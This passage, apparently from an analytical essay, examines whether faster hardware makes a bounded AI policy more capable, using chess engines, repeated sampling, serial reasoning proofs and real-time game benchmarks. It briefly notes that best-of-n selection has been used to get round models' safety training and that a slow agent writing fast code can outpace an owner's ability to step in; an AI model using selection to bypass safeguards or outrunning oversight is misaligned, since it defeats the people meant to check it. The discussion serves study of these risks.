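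*Useful data* also includes an experiment that changed only the program's speed. Stockfish's neural network evaluates a position from sums that the engine normally updates after each move. Its developers switched this shortcut off, so the engine had to recalculate the sums for every position. It still evaluated each position the same way, but it examined 46% fewer positions per second. With a minute per side, it lost about 68 points. If the limit had been on the number of positions instead of on time, it should have played the same moves and taken 1.85 times as long.

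Speed can also make up for a worse program, though less and less well as thinking time grows. At ten seconds per side, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. At a minute per side, the developers estimate that it would need sixteen times as long. (They tested up to eight times, which left it 46 points behind with the lopsided openings.)

Which of two programs is better may depend on how far they search. *Experiments* reports matches between Stockfish 8 and an older engine, ProDeo, with both searching the same number of half-moves ahead. ProDeo scored 92% at a depth of four and 30% at a depth of twelve. The comparison favored ProDeo because Stockfish skips many more continuations at a given depth and so does less work. Still, the reversal fits Russell and Subramanian's point that the best program for one machine need not be the best for another. In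 *Testing against sf7 and timing*, another forum thread, a contributor describes a similar case from 2023, when Stockfish's developers gave the engine a larger network. Its rating fell by about seven points on one testing site, which the contributor blamed on the site's slow processors.

### A coding agent with an hour to work

A language-model agent that loops until a deadline behaves like an engine that plays to the clock, except that part of each round doesn't speed up. In each round, the coding agent from the earlier example waits 22 seconds for its model and 30 seconds for its tests. With an hour to fix a bug, it has time for 69 rounds. If the model's output is 2.5 times faster, a round takes 40 seconds and the agent has time for 90. An infinitely fast model would allow only 120, because the tests would still take 30 seconds.

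The extra rounds count as deliberation because they build on earlier ones. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of producing a working fix and the agent stops as soon as it has one. Its chance of success within the hour is 75% with 69 rounds, 84% with 90 and 91% with 120. A faster agent finishes easy jobs sooner and gets further with hard ones. An agent that has run out of ideas by the thirtieth round, and keeps trying variations of the same wrong fix, would gain nothing from another sixty.

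Owners may set a limit on rounds or tokens as well as a deadline. Suppose an agent has one hour and may use up to 80 rounds. On the slower model, it completes only 69 rounds before the hour ends. On the faster one, it reaches 80 after 53 minutes, so the speed-up gives it eleven more rounds of thought and lets it finish seven minutes early. The owner may have believed that the round limit was stopping the agent on the slower model, when it was actually the deadline.

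If she tested the agent with the slower model and a one-hour deadline, she has never seen what it does after round 69. The program hasn't changed, but she tested Agent(l, M) and now runs Agent(l, kM).

### Step budgets and saved time

One objection is that the owner can keep extra speed from becoming extra thought by limiting the number of steps per decision. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* limits its program to a set number of searches per move for this reason, and so that other work on the same computer can't weaken the program's play.

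Stockfish's developers have made a clock budget serve the same purpose. Volunteers lend them computers of different speeds for test games. According to *Testing against sf7 and timing*, each computer measures how many positions it examines per second and adjusts the time limit to match a standard machine that examines a million per second, so a computer twice as fast as the standard gets half the time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20150403-0240* (2015) documents a Stockfish mode that converts the time for a game into a number of positions before the game starts. A developer added it to stop background programs from distorting test results.

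As the objection says, hardware can get faster without adding more thought before each decision. The usual reply is that somebody has to choose how many steps to allow, and people tend to allow more when each step takes less time.

The history of chess programs supports the reply. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, the computing power used by these programs grew by a factor of 10^8 between 1957 and 2019. If developers had kept the number of steps per move constant, a move that once took three minutes would now take about two microseconds. Instead, they let the programs search more positions. Stockfish's developers likewise treat faster code as a way to make the engine stronger. A change that only makes the code 1% faster has a nearly 85% chance of passing their test for improvements at a minute per side.

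Chess gives its players an unusually strong reason to spend the time, however, because a player gets no reward for moving early. Trading firms, which want to react before their rivals, have the opposite incentive. Most work lies somewhere in between, and Russell and Subramanian have a simple model for it, in which each second of delay costs a fixed amount, as when a taxi is waiting. In the address-reading example, let a correct reading be worth 1 and each second cost 0.1. The operator should choose the running time t that maximises

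1 − e^(−0.9t) − 0.1t.

The best choice is 2.4 seconds, with an accuracy of 88.9%. On a machine ten times faster, 0.9 becomes 9 and the best choice is half a second, with an accuracy of 98.9%. Half a second on the new machine is as much computation as five seconds on the old one, so the operator should use about twice as much computation per letter and still have the answer in about a fifth of the time. On these assumptions, people spend some of the saved time on more steps but keep most of it. If accuracy levelled off more slowly, they would have reason to spend more.

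The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. Anthropic offers speed and effort as separate settings, so its customers can choose more speed without more thought. Since 2024, several companies have sold models that write out long reasoning before they answer, which would have been too slow and expensive for most purposes a few years earlier. That fits the claim that programs take more steps when each step takes less time and money. But these models are new programs trained to reason at length, so their success doesn't show what owners do with an old program on a faster machine.

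An owner who never raises the step budget can still use the saved time for more runs, because the budget limits only a single run. If each run takes a tenth as long, she can do ten in the time one used to take and keep the best result.

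## Whether many runs of a bounded policy can replace longer thought

Ten short runs take about as much computing power as one run ten times as long. If the best of the ten is as good as the long run's answer, an owner can improve the best results a bounded policy can reach just by buying a faster machine. Otherwise, extra runs produce more output and more accidents but add little ability. This is the first question on which the view that speed alone makes a mind dangerous differs from the view that a bounded mind stays bounded.

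The benefit of ten runs depends largely on what the owner does with the results. Ten copies of a translation program can translate ten documents, each no better or worse than before. If they all translate the same document, she gains only if she can tell which version is best.

### Coverage

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures how much repeated runs can achieve when a checker is available. It defines *coverage* as the share of problems that a model solves at least once in n runs. In one experiment, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tried to repair real faults in open-source software, and a repair counted if it passed the project's own tests. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one run per fault to 56% with 250 independent runs. The best single-attempt system of the time, which was built on stronger models, repaired 43%.

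For a single problem, coverage is the chance that at least one run solves it. If a model has a 1% chance per run, its coverage is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 independent runs, and about 95% after 300. If its chance per run is zero, it never solves the problem.

An average score doesn't show which of these cases applies. Suppose a model scores 1% on a test of 100 problems. If it has a 1% chance of solving each problem, 100 runs would solve about 63 of them. If it always solves the same problem and never any of the others, 100 runs would solve only that one.

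Brown and colleagues found both patterns on problems from programming competitions. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of them with one run per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none with 10,000 runs per problem, perhaps because they had seen less code in training. A language model that draws its words at random gives every possible program some probability, so with unlimited runs it would eventually write a correct one. After 10,000 failures on a problem, we can conclude only that the chance of success per run is probably below 3 in 10,000. But if the chance is one in a trillion, a million runs a day would take, on average, about 2,700 years to produce one success.

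### When the checker makes mistakes

The 63% figure holds only if the owner can recognise a correct repair. Suppose instead that each run has a 1% chance of producing a correct repair and a 1% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests, and that the owner keeps the first repair that passes. The chance that at least one repair passes within 100 runs is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Since the first to pass is equally likely to be right or wrong, she has about a 43% chance of ending up with a correct repair and the same chance of ending up with a hidden fault.

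More runs can raise the first figure to at most 50%. Whatever the machine's speed, the limit is p/(p + f), where p is the chance that a run gives a correct answer and f is the chance that it gives a wrong answer that passes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming tasks. They used the tasks' ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set to identify the correct programs. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited runs. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help.

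When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the runs cost nothing. This is because the model solves easy problems early, and later runs go mostly to problems it can't solve. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 50% chance of a correct answer per run and no false passes. The model can't solve the other half, but 1% of its attempts pass anyway. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the owner should stop after six runs. By then she has right answers to 49% of all problems and wrong answers to 3%. After 100 runs, those figures would be 50% and 32%.

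A proof checker such as Lean is built to accept only valid proofs. Software tests are less dependable. In the repair experiment, 11.3% of the faults had tests that could give different verdicts on the same repair, although leaving out those faults hardly changed the result.

Unfortunately, success is easy to check reliably in many harmful tasks, such as opening a lock or guessing a password. A thief who tries every combination needs no judgement, so he gets the full benefit of speed.

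### Votes and scores

When no test can check the answers, an owner can take the most common one or have another model score them. Brown and colleagues tried both on mathematical word problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of runs per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from any selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. On more than half of the problems, the runs included a correct answer that the method failed to pick.

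Voting over many runs turns a policy that draws its answers at random into one that always gives its most common answer. Once it is clear which answer that is, more runs make no difference. Suppose 30% of a model's runs give the right answer and 20% give the most common wrong one. One run is right 30% of the time, but a vote among enough runs is almost always right. If the two shares are swapped, the vote is almost always wrong.

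### How far selection can move a policy

In *best-of-n* selection, the owner makes n runs, scores each answer and keeps the highest-scoring one. Researchers often use the *KL divergence* to measure how far this moves the policy. They take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each answer, then average it over the answers that selection returns. A value of zero means the policy has not changed.

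Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-n the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Earlier papers had treated this as the exact value.

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score and spreading them between 0 and 1, so that a single run is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n runs lands at u with density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the positions where the highest run lands, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

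This calculation is exact if the same answer almost never appears twice. Otherwise the divergence is smaller. For example, if a model is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer, the best of ten is bad only once in 1,024 times, and the divergence is about 0.69, compared with the bound of 1.40.

The bound grows slowly, to 3.6 for 100 runs and 5.9 for 1,000. Selection also can't make an answer more than n times as likely, because the answer has to turn up in one of the n runs before anyone can select it. An answer that appears once in a billion runs appears at most once in ten million when the owner keeps the best of 100. Longer thought has no such limit. Someone who has to multiply 4,718 by 8,653 on the spot will almost never get it right, but with pencil and paper she nearly always will.

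The limit applies to harmful answers too. Suppose the agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, and its owner keeps the highest-scoring of ten runs. If the harmful shortcut happens to score higher, the rate can rise to almost one in 1,000. If harmful runs reliably score lower, the rate falls to practically nothing. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-n to get round models' safety training. The combined system can therefore be more or less dangerous than a single run, even though the policy is the same in every run.

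### Work that has to happen in order

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to explain why some work is hard to split among parallel copies. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle. Ten people can share the pile, but extra people hardly help with the hard puzzle because each entry depends on earlier ones.

Language models have a limit of this sort within each token. A *transformer*, the usual design, passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does an enormous number of calculations at once, but only a limited number can happen one after another before the model produces a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) makes the same contrast and identifies written-out reasoning, or *chain of thought*, as the exception. When the model reads back what it has written,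 each new token adds another pass through the layers. A thousand tokens of reasoning can therefore include about a thousand times as many consecutive steps as one token. A thousand copies that write one token each can perform no more consecutive steps than a single copy writing one token.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a maze-like task. The model gets a list of connections between points, a starting point and two possible exits, and must identify which exit the start leads to. One transformer can solve every such maze with a single chain of reasoning if the chain's length can grow as a fixed power of the maze's size. But if each chain has a fixed length, a vote among many chains barely beats chance on large mazes, even if the number of chains also grows as a power of the maze's size.

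They also studied a simplified model in which each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. If the maze is two separate corridors, each L steps long, then L − 1 look-ups are always enough. A run with (L − 2)/2 look-ups or fewer is right exactly half the time, because that is too few to connect the start to either exit.

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on mazes with detours and dead ends. One learned to write out a whole search, wrong turns included, and solved every maze, even at the hardest setting. Another learned to write only the shortest route, and found no valid route at that setting. It could not compute far enough ahead to choose between paths, so its choices at each junction were close to random. Random choices find the shortest route through the hardest mazes once in 768 attempts, and each additional stage quadruples the number of runs needed for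 a given chance of success.

These were two different programs, but the result was similar when the researchers used only the one that searched, cutting its reasoning short and running more copies to make up for it. For the same total number of tokens, longer reasoning always did better. They add that running more copies becomes a better use of tokens once the reasoning is long enough for the task and extending it further helps little.

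### What the proofs assume

The theorem about voting depends on the unproved conjecture that a class of problems called TC⁰ does not contain another called L. TC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can solve, which include any problem that a transformer of limited precision can solve in a single pass. L consists of the problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, including the maze task.

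Liu and colleagues instead rely on the conjecture that TC is smaller than P. TC is a larger class that lets the depth grow slowly with the size of the problem, and P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. The result about corridors doesn't depend on either conjecture, but it assumes that transformers reason by looking up neighbours, which Mirtaheri and colleagues support with experiments rather than a proof.

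Experts can be wrong about conjectures like these. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several results about other hard problems that had depended on the hypothesis, but the results about serial work do not depend on it. In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it concerns circuits that build polynomials by adding and multiplying, so it doesn't decide either of the conjectures used here. As far as is publicly known, both of those were still open at the end of November.

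In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the refutation lowered his confidence in the related conjecture P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95%, and that the November proof raised it to 96%. The experimental results don't depend on whether TC⁰ contains L. If it did, some fixed-depth network could solve the mazes in one pass, but that network might be too large to build or too hard to train.

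The conjectures, even if true, concern the hardest cases of a problem. Liu and colleagues point out that many cases people meet in practice may have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer, which copies might find in parallel, is often good enough.

### One long run against many at equal cost

Experiments that hold total tokens equal seem to contradict each other. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave a Qwen3 model between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens for each difficult science question. Letting the model revise its answer step by step beat a vote among parallel answers by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested how reliably models carry out long tasks, compared a Gemma 3 model that reasoned in writing with a vote among answers given without reasoning, using equally many tokens. The vote was only slightly better than a single answer without reasoning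 and far worse than written reasoning.

But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that with 16,000 tokens, several separate chains of reasoning did better than one chain that the experimenters artificially prolonged. Prolonging a chain could make the answer worse. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that on problems from a mathematics competition, a vote among independent attempts beat a series of attempts in which the model could see its earlier work, for all three models tested.

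Part of the explanation is probably that every copy in the last two studies had already reasoned at length. Those studies compared thinking again from the start with carrying on after reaching an answer. The Gemma copies had not reasoned at all, so voting had to replace the reasoning itself. The science questions fit this explanation less well.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a task needs a single run of a million tokens, and such a run succeeds 30% of the time. If the owner has only a million tokens, splitting them into ten runs of 100,000 cannot succeed. With ten million tokens, ten full runs have a 97% chance of at least one success, if the runs are independent and the owner can recognise a success. A single run of ten million tokens might well do worse than those ten runs.

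### Agents with millions of tokens

Agents show much the same pattern. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of tasks. Each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the task, and the agent summarised its earlier work when the record grew too long. The researchers then used the recorded runs to work out what would have happened if they had split the same number of tokens among ten shorter runs.

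| Tasks | Total tokens | Solved in one long run | Solved in at least one of ten short runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
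| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten fresh starts help a great deal with questions that need no tools or lasting workspace. On the other three sets of tasks, they outperform one long run only when the total token budget gives each short run about half a million tokens or more. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems, so the difference amounts to a third of a problem.

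These percentages count a problem as solved if any answer was right, which assumes that someone can always identify the right answer. That is realistic for software with good tests, but much less so for medical and expert questions. Ten runs help most on those questions, so an owner would probably get only part of that gain.

Long runs often stopped making progress before they ran out of tokens. When agents got no feedback on whether their answers were correct, between 92% and 100% of runs on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the chance to resubmit added 9 points without it and 25 points with it.

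How much a larger budget helps also depends on the task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, while raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. In a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a test with a small budget may badly underestimate what these models can break into.

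Newer models tended to gain less from having their work split into ten runs. On FrontierMath, three of the six did worse with the split. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often make better use of a single long run. As models improve at this, many separate runs become a poorer substitute for longer thought.

### Fast minds, groups and dogs

Katja Grace suggested in her reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* that a fast single mind can do at least what a comparable group can. For computers this holds exactly, because a machine ten times faster can do the jobs of ten ordinary machines one after another and finish by the same time. But ten ordinary machines can't replace the fast one on a task like the maze, where each step depends on the result of the last.

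Her guide also gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company responds through an employee who tries to stop the thief, which is no quicker than one person acting alone. Having many employees helped the company earlier, when it had months to decide on its procedures.

A fast machine can make ten fresh starts in a row, so it can match the ten separate runs that beat one long run on Humanity's Last Exam. It loses to the group only if it has to continue from its first attempt, as a person who can't forget her earlier ideas may have to. Restarting doesn't help if all the runs share a blind spot, but a group that includes a slower, different program may then solve the problem at once.

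How well a sped-up dog could play chess depends on who checks its moves. Suppose a dog has learned to pick one of 30 legal moves by pressing a button, and picks at random. It would find the best move 40 times in a row about once in 10^59 games, and no speed-up could make that likely. But suppose the dog presses the button 100 times before each move, and a strong chess program chooses among the dog's picks. Those picks would include the best move 97% of the time, so the pair would play very well.

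All the chess knowledge in this pair is in the checker, just as the superintelligence in the scrap-paper argument was in the instructions. A fast human has an advantage over the dog, because people can often recognise a good answer they would rarely have thought of, and then build on it.

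## What speed and longer thought each gain when the world keeps moving

Bugs, mazes and exam questions stay the same while a model works on them, but much of the world keeps changing. In a game of Snake, even the best turn is useless if the model chooses it after the snake has hit the wall. Each second of thought therefore delays action, and a faster machine shortens that delay even if the policy never changes. People who believe that speed alone makes a mind dangerous would expect large gains here, while those who believe that a faster bounded mind stays bounded would expect the gains to stop at whatever the policy could do with unlimited time. Researchers can test both predictions in simulated worlds, where they control the clock.

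### Slowing the game instead of speeding up the model

Almost no one can run a leading model 64 times faster than usual, but anyone can slow a simulated game by the same factor. As Russell and Subramanian noted, this gives the model the same extra steps between events as a faster machine would.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, used 100 small visual games. They could run each game live, slow all its timers and animations by a chosen factor, or pause it until the model acted. In one game, the player has to enter an eight-character code on an on-screen keyboard that keeps turning in three dimensions and changes direction at irregular moments. The model gets a screenshot, works out where to click and sends the click, but by then the key has usually moved. Current agents often take more than ten seconds to choose a single action.

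OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played all 100 games at two effort settings, low and "xHigh", the highest tested. The table shows the share of games it solved.

| Effort | Normal speed | 64 times slower | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 42% | 58% |
| xHigh | 9% | 57% | 75% |

Along each row, the program and its effort setting stay the same and only the time available changes. At xHigh effort, Astra solved 48 more games when they ran 64 times slower, and at low effort it solved 34 more. It could already play these additional games but had been acting too late.

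The rows differ only in effort. Raising it led to one more solved game at normal speed, 15 more when the game ran 64 times slower, and 17 more when the game was paused, so longer thought helped much only when there was time for it. At normal speed, an average attempt took 7.2 minutes at xHigh effort and 4.3 minutes at low effort. The better-considered actions probably came too late to help much.

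The gain from speed was uneven. At xHigh effort, slowing the games fourfold raised the share solved from 9% to 17%. A second fourfold slowdown raised it to 48%, and a third only to 57%. A model that is still too slow after a speed-up gains little from it. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for Astra writes at up to eight times the standard speed. If writing accounts for most of the delay, this would fall between the fourfold and sixteenfold slowdowns, where the share solved rose most.

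One of the two researchers also played 20 of the games at normal speed and solved nine, or 45%, about the same as Astra's rate when the games ran 16 times slower. With only 20 games, the researcher's true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

Some weaker models would gain almost nothing from a faster machine, because they fail most of the games even without time pressure. Aggarwal and Welleck built a second version of each game without that pressure, in which, for example, the keyboard stays still. Astra solved 66% of these at xHigh effort. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 2%, compared with 1% of the original games.

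### Differences between a slow game and a fast machine

Slowing the game makes the model look slightly better than it would on faster hardware. In timing tests, sending an action and receiving the next screenshot took 40 to 50 milliseconds, regardless of how much the game was slowed. When the game runs 64 times slower, this delay takes up less than a thousandth of a second of game time. On a machine that was really 64 times faster, a ten-second decision would take 156 milliseconds, and the same delay would make it about 30% longer.

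The time limits, by contrast, may have made the 48% too low. At xHigh effort, Astra had six hours per game when the game ran 64 times slower but only one hour at the other settings. At 16 times slower, an hour covers less than four minutes of game time, and unfinished attempts counted as failures.

Pausing also gives the model more pictures, not just more time. Before each freeze, it receives three to six pictures covering up to 0.8 seconds, which can show the direction of movement. A live or slowed game returns only one. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some games stay hard for Astra as long as anything moves. The extra pictures may explain part of the 18-point gap between the slowest games and the paused ones.

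### Thought that arrives too late

*REALTIME-BENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer thought on 50 tasks, such as winning an online auction or steering a snake to five apples. One of its clocks, the token clock, makes simulated time depend on how much the model writes. At the standard setting, 64 tokens take one second, so a model that writes 320 tokens before acting acts five seconds late, however fast its hardware is.

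Changing this rate has the same effect as changing the speed of the machine. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 solved 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64, and 62% with the clock paused so that thinking took no time. Raising its effort at 64 tokens per second cut its success from 44% to 30%, the same drop as halving the machine's speed at low effort. With the clock paused, the same increase in effort raised its success from 62% to 70%.

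Higher effort helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused, but results under time pressure were mixed. Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36% on the token clock, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 16% to 8% on a real clock. With 50 tasks, a change of eight points is four tasks, so the direction for any single model may be partly due to chance.

A well-designed program would think less when time is short, but these models often don't. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates and ran out of time after 12.5 seconds. An AI judge reviewed 2,326 failed runs on the real clock and attributed 19% to reasoning that did not fit the time available. It attributed another 13% to acting when the model should have waited, or waiting when it should have acted. Faster hardware would not obviously fix those errors.

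People scored 72% on the games, against 31.7% for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. But on the web tasks, people scored only 7.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52.2%. Tang and colleagues think people needed longer to understand the unfamiliar rules. If so, a player that reacts quickly can still be too slow if it reads slowly.

### Quick and mediocre against slow and good

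A faster but worse model may beat a better one if late answers are worth little. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds per answer, with Jev, which takes about half a second. Jev is a *decision model*, which gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing out its reasoning. Both models played six types of game, including Mario and Tetris, from text descriptions. The table shows their average progress towards a target set at 100.

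| Model | Paused | Normal speed | 1.5 times faster | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 43.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Jev | 28.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol was the better player in five of the six games when they were paused, but it was almost useless when they kept running. Even half a second can be too long. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model saw the board, but its answer took 824 milliseconds. The snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it turned too late and died.

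Speed alone was not enough to score well either. In *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), all ten decision models answered in under a second on average, but their scores ranged from 1.7 to 16.6. On long tasks such as web shopping and coding, four small decision models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, while the best large open model reached 32.9%.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, give a formula for the cost of being late. They consider software that keeps applying a model's last answer until a new one arrives. In a call centre, for instance, the recorder must stop while a customer reads out a card number, and a late answer leaves it running. Suppose there are K correct answers in turn over a period T, and the model needs L seconds to give each one. Even a model that never makes a mistake loses L seconds each time, so its answer is right for a share of

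1 − KL/T

of the period, provided that L is shorter than the time between changes. If the model judges correctly only in a share U of cases, its answer is right for roughly U times as long. On a machine k times faster, L shrinks to L/k, and the share becomes about

U(1 − KL/(kT)).

Suppose the correct answer changes every six seconds for two minutes, so K = 20 and T = 120. A careful model is always right but takes three seconds, and a quick model is right 62% of the time but takes a quarter of a second.

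| Speed-up | Careful model right | Quick model right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 75% | 61% |
| 10 | 95% | 62% |

The quick model performs better on today's machine, but a 25% speed-up is enough for the careful model to overtake it. Beyond that point, more speed can barely improve the quick model's performance, because the quality of its decisions limits it.

The measurements resemble this example. GPT-6 Astra at low effort gave the right answer 99.9% of the time when Lin and Wang ignored timing. When they included timing, its decision was right only 49.5% of the time, on a weighted average over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds. For another 47.4% of the time, the software was applying an answer that had been right when Astra saw the situation but no longer was. Jev dropped from 62.4% to 58.5%, and wrong judgements took up 35.1% of its time. With one update every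 eight seconds, Astra was right 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%.

Lin and Wang also switched off reasoning in two models. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 0.77 seconds sooner, and the share of time its decision was right rose from 52.1% to 55.5%, even though its untimed accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna answered over a second sooner but lost so much accuracy that its share fell from 45.5% to 30.9%. Whether a model should reason less under time pressure depends on how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

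### When a faster trader loses more

Of these studies, the trading experiment in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing for harm. Language models of different sizes traded in a simulation based on one day's prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares, and the simulated exchange gave better prices to faster traders. Kang and colleagues sped up each model by storing its numbers with 8 bits instead of 16. This usually changes a model's answers very little, so it is close to running the same policy on a faster machine.

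When the 14-billion-parameter model's delay fell from 1.30 to 0.80 seconds, its profit for the day rose from 17.2% to 23.1%. But the 7-billion-parameter model's loss grew from 3.3% to 12.9% when its delay fell from 0.62 to 0.39 seconds. Kang and colleagues note that a faster response can increase the rate of loss when the decisions are poor.

A similar speed-up helped the better trader and hurt the worse one, but this was only one day's trading in a simplified market. A profit of over 20% in a day suggests that the market was greatly simplified. The small change in the models' answers may also explain some of the difference.

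Stronger compression eventually eliminated the larger model's earnings. With a fifth of its layers at 4 bits, it earned 26.5%, the best result of all. It earned 12.9% with two fifths at 4 bits and nothing with three fifths.

### Deadlines and other limits on the value of speed

In the same study, models fought each other in the video game *Street Fighter*. Compressing a 3-billion-parameter model to 8 bits cut its delay from 349 to 222 milliseconds, and the compressed model won 72.5% of its matches against the uncompressed version. But each action in the game takes about 200 milliseconds to complete, so answering sooner than that brings no benefit. The fastest model listed, with 1.5 billion parameters and a delay of 142 milliseconds, did badly because it chose poor moves.

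A score alone doesn't show whether a player lost because it acted late or because it chose badly. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, distinguished between these causes in the shooting game Doom. They trained a small program to imitate a scripted teacher, then added a slowed copy of the teacher as a third player. Before every decision, the slowed teacher sends a request to the small program's server, waits for the reply and discards it. It therefore acts about as late as the small program but chooses as well as the original teacher.

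On a Windows computer, lateness reduced shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse choices reduced it by another 6.3 to 8.6. On a Linux computer, lateness no longer reduced accuracy, but worse choices still lowered it by 5.6 points. The small program takes only about two milliseconds per decision, so much of the delay came from how the Windows computer scheduled its work. Someone with that problem might gain more from better scheduling on the computer than from a faster program.

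Deciding more often isn't always better. In another Doom scene, the small program scored higher when it held each action for four game steps than when it chose a new one at every step.

When decisions have a deadline, the value of a speed-up can depend on whether it makes them arrive in time. Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt on which each part reaches a gate 400 milliseconds after a camera sees it and passes through unless a decision arrives first. A perfect inspector lost nothing from delays of up to 380 milliseconds. At delays of 400 milliseconds or more, every decision was too late, so every defective part passed whether the inspector was perfect or mediocre. Cutting the delay from 380 milliseconds to 38 would therefore gain the perfect inspector nothing, while cutting it from 420 to 380 would gain it almost everything. Someone who measured only the first change would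 wrongly conclude that speed hardly matters.

### Slow thinkers that write fast programs

A slow model can get around its delay by handing the urgent part of a task to something faster. In a further experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code that could request screenshots and send clicks while Astra was thinking. The games ran at normal speed, and neither Astra nor its code could access their internals. At xHigh effort, the share of games Astra solved rose from 9% to 31%.

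For the turning keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found the right key by comparing the screen with stored images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. For a safe with rotating gears, its script measured how fast a mark on each gear was turning and released the clutch when the mark was due to reach its target. But a script for balancing a ball on a tilting board failed, and even with code Astra stayed far below the 75% it reached with the games paused.

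Code also made more deliberation useful at normal speed. With code, xHigh effort solved 31 games and low effort solved 14, while without code xHigh solved only one more game than low. The model used the extra thought to write a better script, which it could do before it had to act quickly, instead of to decide each click.

The script is a very limited program, but a capable model wrote it, and together they act on a policy that neither has alone. A model that can write programs is therefore not limited by its own reaction time, which matters for the view that a bounded mind stays bounded. An owner who relies on her agent being slow enough for her to step in should check whether it can run code.

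Pan and colleagues had a slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused or slowed copies of the games, and write short rules for Jev to follow. These included releasing the jump button after landing before jumping again, and keeping an escape route in Snake. After two rounds, Jev's average score at normal speed had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, without help from GPT-6.1-sol during play. The trials mattered, because a single round of advice written without them brought no improvement. The same rules also raised the average scores of three other fast models, by 12.8 points for StartLux 4B, 3.8 for StartLux 27B and 1.4 for MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, although StartLux 27B got worse at two of the games.

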